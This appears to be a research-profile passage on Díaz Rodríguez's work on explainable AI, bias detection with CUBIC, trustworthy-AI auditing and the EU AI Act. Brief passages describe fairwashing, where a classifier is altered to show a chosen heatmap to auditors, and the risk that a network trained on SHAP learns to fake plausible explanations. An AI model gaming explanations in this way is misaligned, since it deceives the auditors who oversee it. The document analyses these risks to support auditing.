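Díaz Rodríguez planned to apply this approach in areas where a model's bad reasoning could do more harm. "Right for the right reasons", the phrase behind the name RRR-XAI, describes a model that gets the correct answer from evidence an expert would accept. CORDIS's *Desvelar la complejidad del aprendizaje profundo* gives the example of a network that predicts COVID-19 from areas of a chest X-ray outside the lungs. If most images of infected patients come from one hospital, the network may only need to recognise that hospital's labels. It would then score well on similar images but fail in another hospital.

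The plan was to study the training data for properties that encourage such shortcuts, and to use expert knowledge and neural-symbolic methods to explain a network's answers in ordinary language, accurately enough that people could correct serious or unfair errors. The two test cases were predicting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and detecting weapons in images from alarm systems and crowds.

Her Leonardo project, IA2, had the same two cases, according to Red Leonardo. Because IA2 was about auditing, its explanations were meant for people who check a system as well as those who build it.

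The results Díaz Rodríguez lists in her CORDIS report on RRR-XAI are mostly reviews and conceptual work on trustworthy AI, along with a study of sex and gender bias in COVID-19 statistics. She gives no results for the X-ray or weapon cases, perhaps partly because the project ended early.

### CUBIC: finding a bias without labelling it

The Leonardo grant also helped to fund *CUBIC*, a method for finding misleading associations that a classifier has learned, without an expert's list of valid ones (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025). Díaz-Rodríguez is the last author of the paper. One example of such a bias is a network that uses the background to tell water birds from land birds. The usual methods require someone to label the backgrounds, suggest possible biases, or collect photographs that the classifier gets wrong, but CUBIC requires none of these.

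It relies on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and CLIP is trained to give matching images and captions similar lists. The classifier being examined separates water birds from land birds with a flat boundary in this space. Its output changes fastest in the direction n, at right angles to the boundary.

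To test the concept "forest", the program encodes the text "bird" and then "bird, forest". The difference between the two points is the shift that the concept causes. With f for the text encoder, L for the general label "bird" and C for the concept, the score is the cosine of the angle between that shift and n:

cos α = n · [f(L, C) − f(L)] / ‖f(L, C) − f(L)‖

In an invented two-dimensional example, let n be (1, 0), pointing to the water-bird side, and suppose adding "lake" moves the point for "bird" from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.9). The shift is (0.3, 0.4) and its length is 0.5, so the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A positive score means the concept pushes the classifier towards "water bird", and a negative score means it pushes the classifier towards "land bird".

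The program calculates this score for about 160,000 concepts taken from image captions and ranks them. Some concepts legitimately score high because they belong to the class itself, so a language model removes them. For a classifier that detects glasses, for example, "spectacles" should score high, but "blonde hair" should not.

The team tested CUBIC on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. By leaving out selected photographs, they created 12 versions of Waterbirds and more than 4,000 of CelebA, each with a known degree of bias. The table shows how often each method's top guesses included the concept that most biased the classifier, when the method had no list of candidates. The rival method, B2T, looks for words that recur in captions of misclassified images.

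| Collection and method | First guess | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, B2T | 33.3% | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, CUBIC | 29.2% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| CelebA, B2T | 4.4% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| CelebA, CUBIC | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.3% |

The Waterbirds results hardly distinguish the two methods. They cover 12 versions with two classes each, so the differences amount to only one or two cases. CUBIC clearly leads on CelebA, but the right concept was missing from its top five more than 60% of the time. When CUBIC was given a list of candidates to select from, its top-five accuracy on CelebA rose to 73.1%.

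CUBIC was better at comparing classifiers than at showing how biased a single one was. On Waterbirds, its scores for a water background ranked the classifiers in almost the same order as the bias that the team measured from their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But one classifier with a moderate bias towards "land bird" scored −0.002, which looks like no bias, while another with almost no bias scored 0.033. Méndez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet convert a score into an amount of bias.

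So far the method handles only two-class classifiers with a flat decision boundary, built on top of CLIP. It also inherits CLIP's gaps, and the authors expect problems in specialised fields such as medical imaging. It would therefore need considerable adaptation to be used on the chest X-rays in IA2.

### Do explanations show a model's real reasons?

All these methods rely on the assumption that an explanation tells people something true about the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged that assumption in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, the person relying on it doesn't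 know which ones.

Rudin also disputes the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. She finds that simple models often do about as well as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by courts in the United States.

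Experiments support her doubts about heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what networks had learned by replacing their trained weights with random ones, yet some kinds of heatmap barely changed. In *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent* (2020), Christopher Anders and colleagues showed that someone can alter a classifier to produce any heatmap they choose without changing how it behaves on the data. An auditor who relied on the heatmap could then approve a discriminatory system.

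Díaz Rodríguez and her co-authors accept part of this criticism. In the X-NeSyL paper, they warn against trusting heatmaps blindly, and Méndez and colleagues cite both experiments as reasons to look for concepts instead. X-NeSyL is also partly the kind of model Rudin wants, because its second stage uses only 14 named numbers, although the detector that produces them is still opaque. The paper's results on the trade-off are mixed, since classifying by parts did better than a standard network on buildings but worse on PASCAL-Part.

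Explanations that are sometimes wrong can still be useful for finding faults. Méndez and colleagues recount that heatmaps helped researchers discover that COVID-19 classifiers were relying on text markers in X-rays. Anyone can check such a finding by covering the text and running the classifier again. Removing the idle agent in Harvest was the same kind of check. A heatmap centred on the lungs is much weaker evidence that a classifier is sound, because the network may still be using the wrong feature within that region. Rudin's advice therefore seems right for decisions where a simple model does equally well. For images, where the raw inputs are pixels, post-hoc explanations are a reasonable way to look for errors if someone then tests for the suspected errors.

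Another risk of training a network on its own explanations arises because X-NeSyL's penalty is based on SHAP. The network could learn to produce SHAP explanations that look right without relying on better evidence. One could test this by covering an element in the photograph and checking whether the predicted style changes as the explanation implies.

Díaz Rodríguez also directed *A Practical tutorial on Explainable AI Techniques*, a thirteen-author paper that *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted in June 2024. It presents basic techniques for different types of data, with the requirements of each and Python notebooks that readers can adapt. DaSCI's *UGR coordinates a manual on explainable artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the tutorial as a way to "verify and certify" the results of complex models. Díaz Rodríguez is more cautious there, saying that explanations are sometimes unsatisfactory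 or hard to validate, for example because they don't use the language of the expert who has to judge them. She would like ChatGPT to be able to put into words what a model has learned, but says that much research remains to be done.

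## From ethical principles to audits and regulation

Explanation methods can expose a fault in a model, but someone still has to decide which faults matter and who is responsible for them. In *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues tried to turn lists of ethical principles into something an auditor can check. She and Javier Del Ser contributed equally. Their co-authors were the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, Marcos López de Prado of Cornell's engineering school, and Enrique Herrera-Viedma and Francisco Herrera, both of Granada.

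### From principles to a system that auditors can check

The argument starts from guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. Under these guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. None of the three is enough alone, since a system can, for example, obey the law and still treat people badly.

The expert group also drew four ethical principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. UNESCO has ten principles and the telecoms company Telefónica has five, but all the lists appeal to human rights and keep responsibility with people. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors think the harder problem is turning such lists into working technology, standards and law.

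Seven requirements narrow that gap: human oversight and people's freedom to decide for themselves; robustness and safety; privacy and data management; transparency; fairness and diversity; the wellbeing of society and the environment; and accountability. The authors explain what each one means, why it matters and which techniques can help meet it.

The draft EU AI Act, which the authors used, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It banned some uses, such as social scoring, and imposed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as selecting job applicants. People using chatbots only had to be told that they were talking to a machine, and almost no duties applied to spam filters. The authors defend regulating AI by its use. Under this approach, the same image classifier could be exempt in a video game but need a full assessment in a hospital.

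Their last step is to require AI systems to be responsible, which they define as auditable and accountable throughout design, development and use, according to the system's specifications and the rules of its field. Auditability means that an assessor can test the system against those rules, general AI law and the specifications. Accountability means establishing who is liable for the system's decisions after it has passed an audit.

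Trustworthy AI is a broader idea than responsible AI. It includes robustness and sustainability, which the authors call irrelevant to responsibility. A responsible system only has to meet the ethical and legal requirements and the specifications of its field. For example, a blueprint by the Coalition for Health AI doesn't explicitly mention environmental wellbeing, so a medical system might count as responsible without an energy audit.

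The paper doesn't always keep to this distinction. It later describes responsible systems as meeting the requirements for trustworthy AI and complying with regulation, which would make responsibility the stricter standard. The narrower definition is more useful, because an auditor can compare a system with a written specification but can't certify that people should trust it. In medicine, that definition would still include robustness, because the law requires it.

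### A hospital triage model

In a hypothetical example, an auditor has come to check a model that a hospital bought from a company. The model scores patients arriving at the emergency department from 0 to 100, and nurses see those with scores of 60 or more before other patients.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of human oversight: people can intervene in every decision, intervene during design and monitoring, or supervise the system's overall use with the power to overrule it. Triage needs the first kind, because a wrong score can do harm within minutes. The auditor would ask how often nurses overrule the model, and might run a simulation with a few deliberately wrong scores to see whether the nurses check scores before approving them.

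The authors list robustness levels from 0, ordinary training without added protection, to 5, which they recommend for high-risk systems. Even level 4 requires proof that the system withstands all known risks, which no hospital could realistically supply. An auditor could ask for results showing how the model performs at other hospitals, during a flu season and on records with missing blood-pressure readings, and for the plan for when the model fails.

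To check privacy, the auditor asks who can open the patient records and why the model needs each item in them. If several hospitals trained the model together, they could have used federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its records and shares only changes to the model. They could also have used differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals. The auditor would want to know how much the noise reduced the model's accuracy.

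Transparency requires a log showing which version of the model produced each score and from what data. Nurses need explanations they can use, and patients should know that a program helped to rank them. If the explanation is that low oxygen raised a patient's score, the auditor can test it by entering a normal oxygen reading and seeing whether the score falls.

A fairness check needs separate results for different groups. Suppose 600 patients in the test data needed urgent care, 200 of them over 75. The model gave a score of 60 or more to 380 of the 400 younger patients, but to only 170 of the 200 older ones. The overall miss rate of 8.3% doesn't show that the model missed 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones.

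Societal and environmental wellbeing is the hardest requirement to audit because it has no obvious pass mark. The auditor could ask whether patients with low scores now wait much longer, whether nurses are losing the skill to triage without the model, and how much electricity the model uses.

To check accountability, the auditor would ask for the names of those who can switch the model off and those who investigate when a patient is harmed. The auditor would also ask how a family can challenge a decision. The company may not be the only one responsible, because, as Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues point out, a user who modifies a ready-made product or uses it for a new purpose can take on the provider's obligations.

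An audit can also go out of date. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a triage model that its provider retrains overnight for about a month after a respiratory outbreak. The provider adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and hospital engineers make their own changes. The provider insists this is still the same system, while many clinicians want a new assessment.

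The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, the commitments that make it trustworthy and how well it meets them do not change. By that test, a retrained model is probably a new system, unless the provider specified the changes in advance. If the test is taken literally, even an improvement would create a new system, so auditors would need to agree on how much change to allow.

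### What the AI Act requires and when

The EU adopted the final Act in 2024 and has since delayed the part that matters most for this argument. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's timeline now gives two dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.
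- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, listed in Annex I. These include medical devices, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*.

A triage model could fall under either date. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, but some triage software also counts as a medical device.

According to the European Commission, providers will have to do the following before selling a high-risk system: assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data, log the system's activity, document how it works, inform the organisation that will use it, provide for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2023 paper has nearly the same list, so its account of the draft is still useful.

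These seven duties don't correspond one to one with the seven requirements. Societal and environmental wellbeing has no equivalent among the duties, and fairness is addressed mainly through data quality. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the duty to manage risk, which covers foreseeable misuse and the skills that users need. An obvious misuse of the triage model would be to send patients with low scores home without examining them.

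Other parts of the Act already apply, including its bans, transparency rules and rules for general-purpose models. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

The 2023 paper relies heavily on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under a regulator's supervision, and at one point treats them as required before sale. The final Act makes applying to a sandbox voluntary but still requires a conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Each member state should have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

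### Risks and benefits for democracy

An audit of one product can miss harm to institutions. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) extends the seven requirements to cover such harm. The paper first appeared in 2025 under a different title. Oier Mentxaka is at Granada, and the other authors include Coeckelbergh, Herrera and Emilia Gómez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

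The authors take five democratic principles from Coeckelbergh's work: freedom, fraternity, equality, the rule of law and tolerance. Fraternity here means solidarity, mutual support and respect for people's dignity. The requirements for trustworthy AI are a means of protecting these principles. The table lists seven risks, the requirements the authors match with them, and one measure they suggest for each.

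| Risk | Requirements used to reduce it | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion of autonomy | Oversight, robustness, transparency | Explanations that support informed choices |
| Unfairness | Robustness, fairness, wellbeing | Checking which groups benefit or lose |
| Power asymmetries | Privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability | Publishing how organisations use data and make decisions |
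| Authoritarianism and totalitarianism | Privacy, transparency, fairness, wellbeing, accountability | Legal limits on surveillance |
| Undermining public discourse | Transparency, fairness, wellbeing, accountability | Independent audits of platforms |
| Undermining democratic principles | Transparency, wellbeing | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Erosion of trust | Transparency, wellbeing, accountability | Outside audits and certification |

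A second list gives seven possible contributions: efficiency, accessibility, security, informed citizens, transparency and accountability, inclusive dialogue across borders, and evidence-based policymaking. None of these is automatic; for instance, translation software can help more people take part in a public consultation, but only if officials consider what they say.

The same use of AI can appear on both lists. In one example, AI may make the allocation of public services more efficient while treating some groups unfairly. Mentxaka and colleagues recommend human oversight, bias tests and a right of appeal. They also suggest comparing wrongful refusals under the AI system with those under the existing process, because explaining a model's output doesn't show whether introducing the model made people better off.

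The same example shows how much the method depends on judgement. Its requirements are oversight, robustness, privacy and transparency, but not fairness, although unfairness is one of the two risks named and the paper's own table assigns fairness to both. Some other links are loose, such as using energy-efficient AI to protect democratic principles. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework works in practice.

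They also argue that "alignment is not enough" because alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, concentrates too much on the aims and outputs of individual systems. A chatbot could serve each user faithfully while its owner gained enormous influence over what the public reads. That risk is a reason to add democratic controls, but it doesn't make alignment less necessary.

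### Public statements

Díaz Rodríguez made a similar case for oversight in an interview with the Granada newspaper IDEAL, which DaSCI (2022) announced on 19 December. She predicted that AI products would come with a leaflet, as medicines do. The Act requires something close to this, but the information goes to the organisation using the system. In the triage case, the hospital would get the leaflet and the patient might never see it.

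In an interview listed on her *Media* page, Díaz Rodríguez describes explainability as a means of reaching trustworthy AI. The interview is undated, but she had just received her Leonardo grant, which suggests late 2022.

In another undated interview, she gave three examples of AI going wrong. A Microsoft chatbot on Twitter began producing racist messages within a day. A program that guessed people's gender from their faces worked well for white men but badly for Black women. Google Photos labelled a group of friends as gorillas, and Google responded by removing gorillas from its search results. This stopped the insult but was no evidence that the classifier had improved, so an auditor who looked only for the offensive label would have missed the problem.

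The page lists nothing dated 2025 or 2026 and nothing about catastrophic risk. She has come closest to a public position on that subject in the 2023 paper, where she and her co-authors discuss the open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't say how likely such a catastrophe is. They present regulation as the way to reach a consensus and write, "We should not regulate scientific progress, but rather products and its usage."

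That position is hard to reconcile with their support, in the same discussion, for closer scrutiny while companies are still developing a system. If a model is dangerous during training or internal testing, rules about products come too late. The Act's rules for general-purpose models partly fill this gap.

### Objections to trustworthy AI

One objection is that people can trust other people and institutions, but not machines. The 2023 paper discusses a related criticism from Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with experts' judgement that a risk is acceptable. They also warn that attempts to engineer public trust may backfire.

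Ferrario draws on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. He applies this to AI through documents that state what a system should do and how well. The provider of a triage model and the hospital can make such commitments, even though the model can't. Díaz-Rodríguez and her co-authors similarly define trustworthiness to include the people and processes around a system. This answers the objection for auditors, who can check whether the provider and the hospital kept their commitments. It works less well for patients, who may see the word "trustworthy" on a product and rely on it more than they should.

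Another complaint is that broad principles let companies and governments look active while changing little. The timetable gives this complaint some support, since the first high-risk duties will come more than eight years after the 2019 guidelines. Mentxaka and colleagues also cite a comparison of voluntary election codes on generative AI, which found many of them hard to enforce and unclear about what counted as harmful. Defenders can reply that the guidelines fed into duties that will be binding, though this reply will be stronger once regulators begin to enforce those duties.

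Checklists also don't resolve conflicts between requirements. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for patients over 75 from 60 to 50. The model now misses 5% of the urgent cases in that group, the same rate as among younger patients. But 120 older patients who could have waited also move to the front of the queue, which delays everyone behind them. Listing "fairness" and "safety" as requirements is not enough to determine whether the change is right.

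Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say that developers should state and assess such trade-offs, and that nobody should use a system if no risk-free trade-off exists. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any medical system and many treatments. A more workable rule would require the hospital to record its choice and its reasons, so that doctors, patients and regulators could challenge them.

An auditor checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently needs sensitive data that privacy rules protect. Legislators can sometimes settle such a conflict in advance. According to Orrick, the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias.

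### The partnership with Herrera and Del Ser

Díaz Rodríguez first worked with Herrera and Del Ser on the explainable AI review, while she was still in Paris. The University of the Basque Country lists eight publications she wrote with Del Ser from 2020 to 2024, and the University of Granada lists five with Herrera. Del Ser also co-wrote at least four of those five. The fifth, from 2022, is probably the X-NeSyL paper, which Herrera co-wrote.

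Díaz-Rodríguez wrote about nine of the 53 publications that the University of Granada listed for her in October 2024 with Herrera, Del Ser or both. They include her broadest work: the 2020 review, a 2023 sequel on what explainable AI still lacks, and *Connecting the Dots*. Her papers with Herrera are about explanation and trust, while those with Del Ser cover a wider range of topics, including continual reinforcement learning and a network that generates designs for rings.

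The 2023 group has largely stayed together. All of its authors except Del Ser also worked on the democracy paper.
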